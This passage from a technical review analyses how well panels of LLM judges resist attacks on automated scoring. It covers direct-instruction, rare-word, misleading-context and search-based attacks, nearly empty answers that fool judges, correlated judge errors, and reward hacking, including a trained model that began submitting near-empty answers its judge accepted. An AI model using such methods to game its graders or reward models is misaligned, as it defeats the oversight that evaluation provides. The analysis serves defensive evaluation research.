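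The paper doesn't specify which judge the search targeted in the panel tests, or whether the search ever received the panel's combined score. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a panel would resist an attacker who can query the whole panel.

### Why voting helped

Maloyan estimates each judge's chance of being right under attack as 1 minus the success rate of the automated search. This gives 0.57 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.54 for GPT-4, 0.42 for Llama, 0.28 for the larger Gemma and 0.26 for the smaller one. Three of the five judges therefore fail Condorcet's competence condition, and he says that the theorem does not explain his results. Judges can fail the condition even without an attack. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 LLMs caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time.

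Maloyan's explanation, which he calls a hypothesis that fits the data, is that attacks tuned against one model only partly transfer to others. The 0.26 for Gemma comes from texts tuned against Gemma, and the 0.57 for Claude from texts tuned against Claude, but a panel receives a single text. A text tuned against Gemma may not affect GPT-4, Claude and Llama, which can then outvote Gemma.

This hypothesis is sensible for the automated search, but it doesn't explain why the panels did just as well against the other three attacks. Those attacks were not tuned to any judge, so the rates for single judges already show what happens when all the judges receive the same kind of text.

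The five-judge results are surprisingly good. At the published rates, the five named judges fail about 293 times in total on 100 texts attacked by the automated search. A text that loses the vote can account for at most two failures, and a text that wins can account for at most five. If only 27 texts won, there could be at most 27 × 5 + 73 × 2 = 281 failures, which is too few. At least 31 texts must win, however the failures overlap. The table gives this minimum for each kind of attack, along with the rate that independent failures would produce.

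| Attack | Average of the five judges | Panel of five, if failures were independent | Panel of five, lowest possible | Panel of five, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 49.3% | 48.7% | 15.5% | 18.7% |
| Rare words | 41.1% | 33.3% | 1.9% | 15.3% |
| Misleading context | 52.5% | 54.8% | 20.9% | 22.5% |
| Automated search | 58.6% | 66.3% | 31.0% | 26.8% |

Partial transfer can explain why the last row falls below the minimum, because the panel presumably faced texts tuned against only one of its members. The misleading-context row is harder to believe. A rate of 22.5%, when the minimum is 20.9%, requires the judges' failures to be spread out almost perfectly, close to what Kuncheva and colleagues call the pattern of success. Real scorers tend to fail together. The BERT models in the medical exam study mostly did, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports heavily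 correlated errors among LLM judges even on ordinary texts. Maloyan and Namiot's own transfer rates don't suggest such a spread either. A direct instruction that had fooled one open judge fooled another 62.6% of the time, close to the open judges' average rate of 61.4% for that attack, so their failures look roughly independent.

There are innocent explanations. The five-judge panels may have included Mistral or Phi, whose individual rates are unpublished, although both are small open models and would have to be more resistant to attack than the others to lower the minimum. Numerical scores could also explain the result, because the minimum applies strictly only to verdicts. Three of five scores can each shift by 2 points without moving the median if they stay on the same side of it. Some of the "successes" against single judges may also have come from instability rather than manipulation.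 Maloyan and Namiot compared each attacked text with the original, not with the original plus harmless padding, and a median would smooth out erratic reactions to added text.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The search's success rate averages 58.6% across judges but 60.5% across tasks, though both averages should cover the same 1,000 trials. Larger, more varied panels were probably harder to fool, since the trend holds for all four attacks, but the figures are not reliable enough for an operator to plan on a particular reduction.

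### Splitting a panel and winning its vote

Maloyan and Namiot took the rare-words attack from "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", a contest on the data-science competition site Kaggle. By their account, contestants submitted short essays, several LLM judges scored each one, and the prize went to the essays on which the judges disagreed most. The organisers wanted to know whether someone could get a single judge to give an inflated score far from the group's consensus.

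An examinee trying to cheat a panel wants a high final mark, whereas a contestant may be rewarded for the spread of the judges' marks, measured by the standard deviation. Suppose three judges mark out of 9. Marks of 9, 0 and 0 have the same standard deviation as marks of 9, 9 and 0, so such a contest would value them equally, but the median is 0 in the first case and 9 in the second. A contestant can also gain by pushing a mark down, which doesn't help a cheat. A text that earned 9 from every judge would be the perfect attack on a panel but would score nothing in the contest, because the marks would have no spread.

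The experiment fits this reasoning. The rare-words attack, modelled on the contest's winning entry, was the least successful of the four attacks against all five judges, though the contest may have used different models. The contest shows that LLM judges can score the same text very differently, and voting depends on such differences. It can't show how common they are, because the contestants deliberately looked for them. A text that splits a panel is also easy to spot, so an operator who sends disagreements to a human marker would presumably catch most good contest entries.

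### Older and newer judges

The judges in this experiment are now old. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and the Claude version from February 2024, and the open models were small even when they came out. Newer judges can be much harder to fool with simple attacks. Li and colleagues' hand-written injections rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas Maloyan and Namiot's direct instruction worked on Claude 3 Opus 29.8% of the time. The two tests used different texts and definitions of success, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

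If one judge already resists most attacks, a panel has fewer failures left to prevent, and adding weaker judges may do more harm than good. More elaborate attacks still worked on the newer Claude, and attacks could transfer between current models more or less often than measured here. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 works selected from 863 and described dedicated studies of LLM judge security as scarce.

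## Simulated corruption of panel members

Maloyan and Namiot's panel results are hard to interpret partly because they don't show which judges each attack fooled. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by taking the scores that LLM judges gave to ordinary texts, then overwriting some of them or adding judges that give bad scores. They then compare ways of combining the scores. The researchers therefore know which scores are bad, but they don't test texts written to fool a judge.

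### Why one judge can move the mean

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) uses Peter Huber's 1964 model of bad data. Each judge has a contamination rate, c. With probability 1 − c, the judge gives the true mark plus a random error that averages zero. With probability c, the score could be anything. The model makes this draw separately for every judge and every text.

With k judges, the mean then misses the true mark by an average of

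(1/k) × Σ cᵢ × (judge i's average bad score − true mark)

Suppose one judge out of five returns 503 instead of 3 on 10% of texts. The panel's mean score is then too high by 0.1 × 500 / 5 = 10 points on average. Using ten judges, with one still faulty, would halve this error, but a bad score of 1,003 would restore it, so adding judges doesn't put an upper limit on the error.

In practice, a range check would reject a mark of 503 before it reached the average. With marks limited to a scale from 0 to 4, one judge out of three can move the mean by at most 1.33.

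Most real failures are less dramatic. When the researchers' software couldn't read a judge's output, it recorded zeros. Across their 13 judges, this happened on an average of 0.6% of texts in one benchmark and 3.4% in another. (In the second benchmark, their chart puts the worst of the 13 at 16%, although their text gives 33% for the smallest judge.)

### The geometric median

Acharya and colleagues replace the mean with the geometric median. If each judge gives several marks, those marks define a point in space. The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total straight-line distance to the judges' points x₁, …, xₖ:

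minimise over z: Σ ‖z − xᵢ‖

When there is only one mark per text, this is the ordinary median.

Suppose three judges mark an essay out of 10 for content and style. Judge A gives 4 for content and 2 for style, judge B gives 2 and 4, and judge C, which is corrupted, gives 10 and 10. Without C, the average would be 3 for both content and style.

| Rule | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.33 | 5.33 |
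| Separate median for each mark | 4 | 4 |
| Geometric median | 3.58 | 3.58 |

The geometric median has no general formula, so a program finds it by repeated averaging. It starts at the mean, which is 3.59 from A and from B and 6.60 from C. It then weights each judge by 1 divided by its distance, which gives A and B 0.28 each and C 0.15. The weighted average is 4.50 for both marks. The next two rounds give 3.98 and then 3.73 for both marks, and the process settles at 3.58.

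If C gave 1,000 for both content and style, the mean would rise to 335, but the geometric median would still be 3.58. Each judge pulls the result towards its own point with equal strength, however far away that point is, so only C's direction matters. But if B and C both gave 10 for content and style, the geometric median would be 10 for each, while the mean would be 8 for content and 7.33 for style.

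### Results by type of corruption

Acharya and colleagues used 13 open-weights models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters as judges. The judges marked 1,000 texts from HelpSteer 2, which people had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes; 1,000 from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had rated; and 100 from HelpSteer 3. To simulate corruption, Acharya and colleagues formed four panels of three judges and gave each judge's marks on each text a chance of up to 50% of being replaced.

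Error in the table is the square root of the average squared difference from the reference mark, so large misses count heavily. The figures are for HelpSteer 2.

| Corruption | What replaces a judge's marks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 for every attribute | The two rules stay within about 0.3 of each other |
| Inverted | The top mark minus the true mark | The two rules stay within about 0.3 of each other |
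| Random extremes | 0 or the top mark, chosen at random for each attribute | Error of 1.45 for the mean and 1.18 for the geometric median, at 30% corruption |
| Far outliers | Scores centred 10 points above the truth, with enormous variation | Error of about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median, at 40% corruption |
| Ordinary noise | The true mark plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 | The mean is slightly better |

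The far outliers produce the most striking ratio, about 540 to 1, but the geometric median also failed, since its error of 9.2 is more than twice the width of a scale from 0 to 4. Scoring every text 2 would never give an error greater than 2. A range check would have helped far more than a better average. With three judges and 40% corruption, at least two judges are bad on 35% of texts, and no rule that relies on the majority can correct for that.

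Zeros are a more realistic test, and the geometric median had little advantage there. To see why in a simplified case, suppose the true mark is 3 and each of three judges independently has a 30% chance of giving 0 and otherwise gives 3. The median is exactly right on 78% of texts and the mean on only 34%. Yet the median's root-mean-square error is 1.39, higher than the mean's 1.20, because the median is off by the full 3 points whenever at least two judges give 0. The mean has the lower error here whenever the corruption rate is above one in six.

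The geometric median works better when corrupted judges return random extremes than when they return zeros. If two of the three judges return only zeros, their scores are identical and outweigh the third judge's. If they return random extremes on five attributes, their scores rarely match on all five, so the uncorrupted judge still has some influence. Taking a separate median for each attribute worked less well against random extremes because it ignores how a judge's marks relate across attributes. The geometric median would not have this advantage in an exam with one mark per answer.

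The control with ordinary noise matters because averaging is the best way to cancel errors that are as likely to be high as low. All three rules improved as the researchers replaced more scores with noisy versions of the truth, presumably because the noisy versions were more accurate than the real judges' scores. With no corruption, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's and at most 6.4% higher, a small increase given the protection it offers against the more harmful kinds of corruption.

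Acharya and colleagues also emphasise that a panel totalling 38 billion parameters beat a single model with 675 billion, with an error of 1.18 against the single model's 1.55 at 30% random extremes. Averaging the panel's scores instead of taking their geometric median gave an error of 1.45, so roughly a quarter of the improvement came from having a panel and the rest from the geometric median. Going from one judge to three reduced the error sharply, but a fourth judge made little difference.

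### Learning how far to trust each judge

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, takes a different approach, which is to learn how much weight each judge deserves. The method borrows from item response theory, which testing organisations use to estimate candidates' ability from their answers. Each text has a hidden quality, θ. Each judge has a sensitivity, s, and a threshold, b, for each step on the marking scale. The chance that the judge gives a text at least mark r is

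P(mark ≥ r) = 1 / (1 + exp(bᵣ − sθ))

The thresholds allow for harsh and lenient judges, while the sensitivity measures how closely a judge's marks follow quality. With a threshold of 0, a judge with a sensitivity of 2 gives at least mark r to 12% of texts of quality −1 and to 88% of texts of quality +1. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.2, the figures are 45% and 55%, so its marks provide very little information about quality. A judge's weight is roughly proportional to s², so the first judge counts about 100 times as much as the second.

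AGORA learns all this without human marks. It estimates each text's quality from the current sensitivities, re-estimates the sensitivities from those qualities, and repeats. A judge whose marks rise and fall with the other judges' marks gets a high sensitivity. AGORA also applies a horseshoe prior, a penalty that pulls the sensitivities of uninformative judges towards zero but leaves those of informative judges nearly unchanged.

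Ahn tested this shrinkage on 1,600 news summaries from SummEval and 360 dialogue responses from Topical-Chat. He added two adversarial judges to a panel of five. Each reversed an existing judge's scores, so on a five-point scale a 5 became a 1 and a 4 became a 2. The table shows the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings.

| | SummEval, clean | SummEval, two adversarial judges | Topical-Chat, clean | Topical-Chat, two adversarial judges |
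|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without shrinkage | 0.551 | 0.527 | 0.697 | 0.663 |
| With shrinkage | 0.554 | 0.535 | 0.705 | 0.680 |

Shrinkage helped more when the panel included adversarial judges, but the gains were small. The two adversarial judges lowered the correlation on SummEval by 0.024 without shrinkage and by 0.019 with it. On Topical-Chat, they lowered it by 0.034 without shrinkage and by 0.025 with it.

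A mirrored judge is very informative, because anyone who knows about the mirroring can reverse its marks. A ridge meta-model trained on human marks could do this by giving the judge a negative weight. AGORA allows only positive sensitivities, so it can at most ignore the judge.

Ahn doesn't report how other rules performed with the mirrored judges. The closest comparison is a test that added as many as eight judges giving random marks, using 50 texts at a time. It included the mean and Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979 that also estimates each judge's reliability without human marks.

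| Rule | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | fell from 0.536 to 0.436 | fell from 0.703 to 0.612 |
| Dawid–Skene | fell from 0.533 to 0.469 | fell from 0.697 to 0.671 |
| AGORA | stayed between 0.543 and 0.562 | stayed between 0.689 and 0.712 |

The mean degraded most because it gives a judge that marks at random the same weight as a good one. For each true mark, Dawid–Skene estimates how often each judge gives each possible mark. On a five-point scale, that requires 25 numbers per judge, compared with AGORA's five, and 50 texts are too few to estimate all 25 well.

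Ahn tested the median only on clean panels. The median roughly matched the mean on SummEval (0.523 against 0.521) but did worse on Topical-Chat (0.643 against 0.672), perhaps because the median of a few whole-number scores produces many ties. So neither study compares a median with learned weights under the same corruption.

### Bad on every text, or fooled by this one

Ahn's random and mirrored judges perform badly on every text, so their records show that they are unreliable. An attack, however, may fool a scorer that has an excellent record. Whether learned weights or a vote will give better protection depends largely on whether a scorer's failures show up in its record.

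In this invented example, five scorers mark an essay that deserves about 3 out of 10. The scorers' weights come from their performance on earlier answers.

| Marks from A, B, C, D, E | Reason for the 9s | Learned weights | Weighted score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 3, 4, 9 | E gives every text a 9 | 0.25 each for A to D, 0 for E | 3.0 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 3, 4, 9 | This essay fools E | 0.20 each | 4.2 | 3 |
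| 3, 2, 9, 9, 9 | C, D and E give every text a 9 | 0.50 each for A and B, 0 for the rest | 2.5 | 9 |
| 3, 2, 9, 9, 9 | This essay fools C, D and E | 0.20 each | 6.4 | 9 |

The first two rows contain the same marks, so the median, which depends only on the marks in each row, is 3 in both. The weighted score is right only when E has already lost its weight because of its earlier behaviour.

In the third row, learned weights do better because, unlike the median, they can discount a majority of scorers if those scorers have always been useless. In the last row, both rules fail, though the weighted score fails by less.

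Unlike ridge weights, AGORA's weights vary somewhat from text to text, because a judge may distinguish good texts from excellent ones better than it distinguishes poor from average. But disagreeing with the rest of the panel doesn't lower a judge's weight. If many texts in a batch carried the same attack, the fooled judge's sensitivity might drop, but a single attacked text among thousands without the attack would have almost no effect on it.

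A median also limits the effect of outlying scores from uncorrupted judges. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal advice from LLMs, uses the median of three judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't decide the score. On the two measures that need the most professional judgement, switching to the mean would change more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

Weights can also vary by text. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that predicts how reliable each judge will be on a given text, selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores by it. This might catch a text that fools a normally good judge, but presumably only if the predictor has learned to recognise that kind of text.

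Another possibility is a weighted median, which sorts the marks and picks the one at which the running total of the weights passes one half. It would handle the first three rows of the table, but neither study tested it. Acharya and colleagues suggest a similar method, which corrects each judge's known bias and then takes the geometric median, but they leave it to future work.

### Texts that move several scorers at once

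Random corruption is easier to resist than a good attack because random errors can cancel out, and errors that arise separately seldom affect most of the panel at once. Suppose each of five scorers goes wrong on 30% of texts and gives either the top or the bottom mark, while uncorrupted marks lie in between. The table shows how often the median rises to the top mark.

| How the scorers go wrong | Texts that get the top mark |
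|---|---|
| Separately, up or down at random | 2.7% |
| Separately, always up | 16.3% |
| All together, always up | 30% |

An examinee wants a higher mark, so the first row doesn't describe cheating. All the scorers read the same text, so a real attack probably falls between the other two rows. Acharya and colleagues draw the corruption separately for each scorer, so their experiments don't cover the last row.

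A minority of corrupted scorers can still shift the median if their errors go in the same direction. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses five LLMs to rate medical answers for harm, states that two bad jurors leave the median equal to the median of the other three. This is guaranteed only if one bad score is too high and the other too low. If the honest scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and both bad scores are 1.0, the median is 0.3, the highest honest score, instead of 0.2.

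Learned weighting methods such as Dawid–Skene and log-odds weighting assume that judges err independently. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan warn in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that these methods can assign high confidence to wrong labels when judges share failures.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the texts themselves, using panels of 11 to 20 small LLMs. One test compared scores on a ten-point scale before and after emojis and formatting, or a fake citation, were added to a response. The majority vote changed by an average of 0.92 points with emojis and formatting and 0.82 with a fake citation, while the mean changed by 0.51 and 0.33. When a change shifts many judges' scores slightly, there is no outlier for a vote to discard, and the most common score can jump by a whole point.

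In another test, the judges had a reference answer and received worthless answers built from a punctuation mark or a stock phrase such as "Solution". Majority voting accepted 44% to 67% of these answers, depending on the phrase, and a method with learned weights accepted 50% to 59%. Both methods performed poorly, and neither was reliably better than the other.

Zhao and colleagues' own method tries to distinguish agreement due to quality from agreement due to shared influences, such as a preference for long answers. It accepted none of the worthless answers for two of the six phrases, but 37% to 50% of them for the other four. They don't report how many genuine answers it rejected in this test, which matters because a rule that rejected every answer would also have accepted no worthless ones.

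## How often scorers make the same mistakes

A vote corrects one scorer's mistake only if most of the other scorers don't make it too. Several studies have measured how much the mistakes of LLM judges overlap, mostly on texts not written to deceive them.

### The effective number of votes

Give each scorer a 1 for every text it gets wrong and a 0 for every text it gets right. The correlation between two scorers' lists is 1 if they fail on exactly the same texts and 0 if their failures are unrelated. Suppose k scorers fail equally often and every pair has correlation r. If v is the variance of one scorer's errors, the variance of their average is

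(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

For n independent scorers it would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In real ensembles the correlation differs from pair to pair, so r is the mean. For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2. More judges would add little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6 here.

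The formula describes how much information an average contains, but it doesn't predict how often a majority is right. In the earlier example of three scorers and ten attacks, one arrangement lets six attacks through and another lets two through, yet both have a correlation of (0.2 − 0.4²) / (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.17, and therefore 2.25 effective votes. In the pattern of success, the correlation is −0.25, and the three scorers are equivalent to six independent ones.

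### Nine judges from seven families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested nine LLMs from seven companies as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Each of these three tests used 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli added 1,000 items from RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses.

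| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene weights | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Inverse-correlation weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
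| Majority vote, if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The last row comes from a simulation in which each judge makes errors at its actual rate for items of similar difficulty, but independently of the other judges. The real panel scored 7 to 22 points lower than this simulated panel. It beat its best member by two items in 1,000 on MNLI, but scored 2.5 to 6.5 points below its best member on the other datasets.

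The comparison slightly favours the best judge, because Kohli needed the right answers to pick it. The best judge also varied by dataset, with Qwen3-32B doing best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so an operator who can't tell which judge suits a new exam may still do better with the panel than by guessing which judge to use.

Some of the shared mistakes are debatable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but on average 35% of the human annotators had given the same answer as the panel. Ambiguity doesn't explain all the shared mistakes, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. People share mistakes too, but less. By the same formula, ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

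### Looking for judges that err differently

Using judges from different companies does little to reduce shared mistakes in these data. Pairs of judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44 on MNLI, against 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the mean correlation, to 0.46, and lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%.

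Hossain and colleagues found the same with newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. The errors of five small open models on the same comparisons had a correlation of only 0.20, and the average correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07. Adding the five small models to a panel of six leading ones therefore raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, and the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of comparisons, less than the 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

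Another approach is to ask one judge several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audited juries on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons chosen to mislead judges. Repeated answers from the same Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, which makes five votes worth less than 1.05 independent votes. For MiniMax models, the correlation was about 0.7, which makes five votes worth 1.3 to 1.4. The smallest Qwen3 model was 46.3% accurate with one vote and 48.2% with five. Because it was wrong more often than right, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Juries of different models did worse than they would have if their votes were independent.

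Scorers of different types might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted mark and write no text, on nine datasets that included university students' chemistry answers and essays by language learners. Jev, one of the decision models, was the most accurate scorer on the chemistry answers, at 81.0%. A majority vote of three LLM judges was 2.8 points less accurate (95% interval 0.1 to 5.4). The three judges' majority or median did not beat the most accurate single scorer among Jev and the three judges on any of the nine datasets, and on the essays it was 12.8 points behind Gemini, one of the three judges.

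They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of seven datasets with graded marks, 84 in all. They left out the chemistry answers because those were marked yes or no. The median of the three LLM judges repeated 82 of the 84 errors. Individual LLM verdicts repeated Jev's error 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

Human raters had also disagreed on most of these texts, so some of the "errors" may be matters of taste. Taste can't explain the shared errors in the medical dataset, where physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 sampled errors and the LLM judges still repeated Jev's verdict 32 times out of 36. The other decision model was a retrained open LLM, and the LLM judges' median repeated 73 of its 84 most confident errors. A scorer that gives its answer in a different form may still have learned from much the same material. An ensemble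 would probably benefit more from scorers that work in different ways, such as GPT-4 and the similarity matcher in the medical exam study, each of which was weakest on attacks that the other mostly rejected.

### What weights can recover

The learned weights in Kohli's table barely improved on a plain vote. The nine judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged from 64% to 72%, so when votes are weighted by accuracy, even the four best judges together have less weight than the other five. Accuracy weights can therefore change the result only when no label has a majority, and on MNLI they got two more items right than the plain vote.

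Inverse-correlation weights account for overlap by giving less weight to judges whose errors resemble those of the others, much as least squares does in stacking. They produced the best combined result on three datasets and the worst on AlphaNLI, 2.5 points below the plain vote. They are unstable for the same reason as the earlier least-squares weights on two highly correlated scorers. A ridge penalty might have made them more stable, but Kohli didn't test one.

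Balasubramanian and colleagues benefited more from modelling the dependence between scorers when they did so separately for deserving and undeserving answers. An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose scorers A, B and C each accept 90% of deserving answers, independently. On undeserving answers, A and B share a weakness and accept the same 20%, while C accepts a different 20%, with no overlap. A and B then accept an answer that C rejects in 8.1% of deserving cases and 20% of undeserving ones.

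| Type of answer | Assuming independence | Allowing for the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Undeserving | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160 |

If the two types of answer are equally common, a rule that treats the scorers' errors as independent accepts the answer at odds of 5 to 2. Accounting for the shared weakness changes the decision to rejection at odds of 2 to 1.

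The method uses an Ising model, from the physics of magnets, to estimate how strongly each pair of judges' votes go together, without needing marked answers. With six LLM judges, it was right 90% of the time on whether a passage answers a question, compared with 80% for majority voting. It was right 79% of the time on whether a comment is toxic, compared with 69%, and 68% of the time on whether a summary is accurate, compared with 60%. A simpler version, which assumes the judges are linked in the same way on good and bad answers, scored between the two methods.

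These gains are much larger than any in Kohli's table, but the tasks and judges were different, and part of the gain may come from learning how many votes an answer needs instead of always requiring half. The main comparison also leaves out the best single judge. All of the texts were ordinary. If a model is trained only on texts where judges A and B fail together, it would not give less weight to agreement between A and C when an attack fools them both.

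### Disagreement as an alarm

An operator can send texts on which the scorers disagree to a human marker instead of relying on the majority vote. In Kohli's MNLI test, the majority of the nine judges was wrong on 36.9% of the 681 items where they disagreed. The judges were unanimous on the other 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

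Sending every disagreement to a person would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but people would have marked 68% of the items. If review required at least two dissenting judges, people would have marked 50% of the items and caught about 213 errors. Disagreement is a useful filter for ordinary errors but a weaker one for cheating, because an examinee who finds a text that fools every judge can use it repeatedly without triggering a review.

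Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured how often LLM judges accept the same false statements. They made 300 false statements by changing a number in true ones and another 300 by changing a name, then asked three small open LLMs to accept or reject each one without any reference. The correlation between the judges' false acceptances was 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. All three accepted the same false statement more often than they would have if their errors were independent, by a factor of 3.1 for numbers and 18.1 for names.

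The larger multiple doesn't mean that more false names got through. If each judge accepts a share p of the false statements, the share accepted by all three can't exceed p. That share would be p³ if the judges erred independently, so the multiple can't exceed 1/p². A multiple of 18 is possible only if p is below about 24%.

The proposed remedy is to test the panel in advance on statements known to be false. If the judges' mistakes overlap too much, the same judges use a trusted reference to recheck every statement that the majority accepts. In the best case, where the references were known to be right, the judges never unanimously accepted a false statement. With references from a basic search tool, the panel accepted fewer false statements than it did without references, but it also rejected more true ones.

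A scorer's own confidence is another possible way to flag errors, but it can also miss the errors that scorers share. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, Jev was usually less confident when it was wrong, but the LLM judges repeated 81% to 93% of its highly confident errors, depending on the dataset. Passing Jev's less confident verdicts to one of the three LLM judges saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single scorer among Jev and those judges.

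### Nearly empty answers

Exam boards have marking keys, so they can give every judge a trusted reference from the start. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *CARE*, showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that a judge with a reference can still accept bad answers. They were training a language model on the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B, a large open judge, when the model stopped solving problems and began submitting nearly empty answers. The judge, which was given the reference answers, accepted about 90% of them.

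They then tried ten such texts on a range of judges, using five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. None of the texts contained any part of a solution. The table gives the average false positive rate and the highest rate for a single text on a single set of questions.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
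| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained with nearly empty answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Judge models from four companies accepted texts that any human marker would reject. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the student's. GPT-4 did something similar in the medical exam study when it credited students with a diagnosis that it had worked out itself. Tests with the question removed from the prompt partly support this explanation. The change cut Qwen2.5 72B's false positive rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning.

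They didn't test a mixed panel, but the individual rates limit how well one could do. On problems from an American mathematics competition, GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 3.6%, 0.4% and 28.2% of the nearly empty answers. Any majority of the three must include GPT-4o or GPT-o1, so a vote could accept at most 4.0%, far less than Claude alone. On school arithmetic, the rates were 21.5%, 17.6% and 4.7%. The vote would accept about 5% if the failures were independent and up to 21.9% in the worst case. In either case, Claude alone would do as well or better.

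Zhao and colleagues reduced these errors with adversarial training. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as incorrect. They then retrained Qwen2.5 7B on these examples and 160,000 ordinary ones. Its false positive rate fell to 0.1% on the ten test texts, which were not in the training data. A version trained on the ordinary examples alone agreed with human markers practically as well and already had a false positive rate of only 1.1%, so most of the improvement probably came from training the model to mark at all.

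The general-purpose judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and current judges may reject these particular texts. But the 2026 *CARE* tests suggest that small models still often accept similar texts.

### From honest texts to attacked ones

Most of the correlations in this section come from honest texts, and correlations under attack can be higher or lower. They will be higher if the attack exploits a shared weakness that honest texts rarely expose. Few honest students hand in a nearly empty answer, so a panel's members could seem to make different mistakes on a thousand real scripts even if most of them would accept such an answer. Correlations will be lower if an attack is tuned to one judge and works only partly on the others. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, a plain instruction to give a high score fooled the open judges almost independently of one another, whereas open judges' errors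 on ordinary comparisons were clearly correlated.

None of these studies measured both correlations for one panel of different models. A low correlation under attack would not guarantee safety anyway, since Hossain and colleagues found that it can fall while the majority's decisions get worse. If an attack fools all five scorers every time, their errors never vary, so the correlation is undefined. It is also undefined if an attack always fools one scorer and never the other four, even though the vote always fails against the first attack and never against the second. To find out how a panel handles an attack, an operator has to run the attack on all the scorers and count how often most of them accept the same text.

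## What happens when text is optimised against the whole ensemble

An attacker can also test a text against the whole ensemble if the operator returns the combined score and accepts another attempt. The best evidence on this comes from AI development, where companies train a language model, called the policy, to write text that reward models score highly. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where the score rises but the quality of the text doesn't.

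### Two ways to search for a high score

In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n texts for the same prompt, the ensemble scores them all, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. The policy itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning it does: after each round of scoring, training makes high-scoring texts more likely, often over thousands of rounds. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

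reward = ensemble's score − β × log(text's probability under the trained policy ÷ its probability under the original)

With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, a text that training has made 100 times more likely loses 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46 points. The penalty limits the search, but it applies to good changes as well as bad ones.

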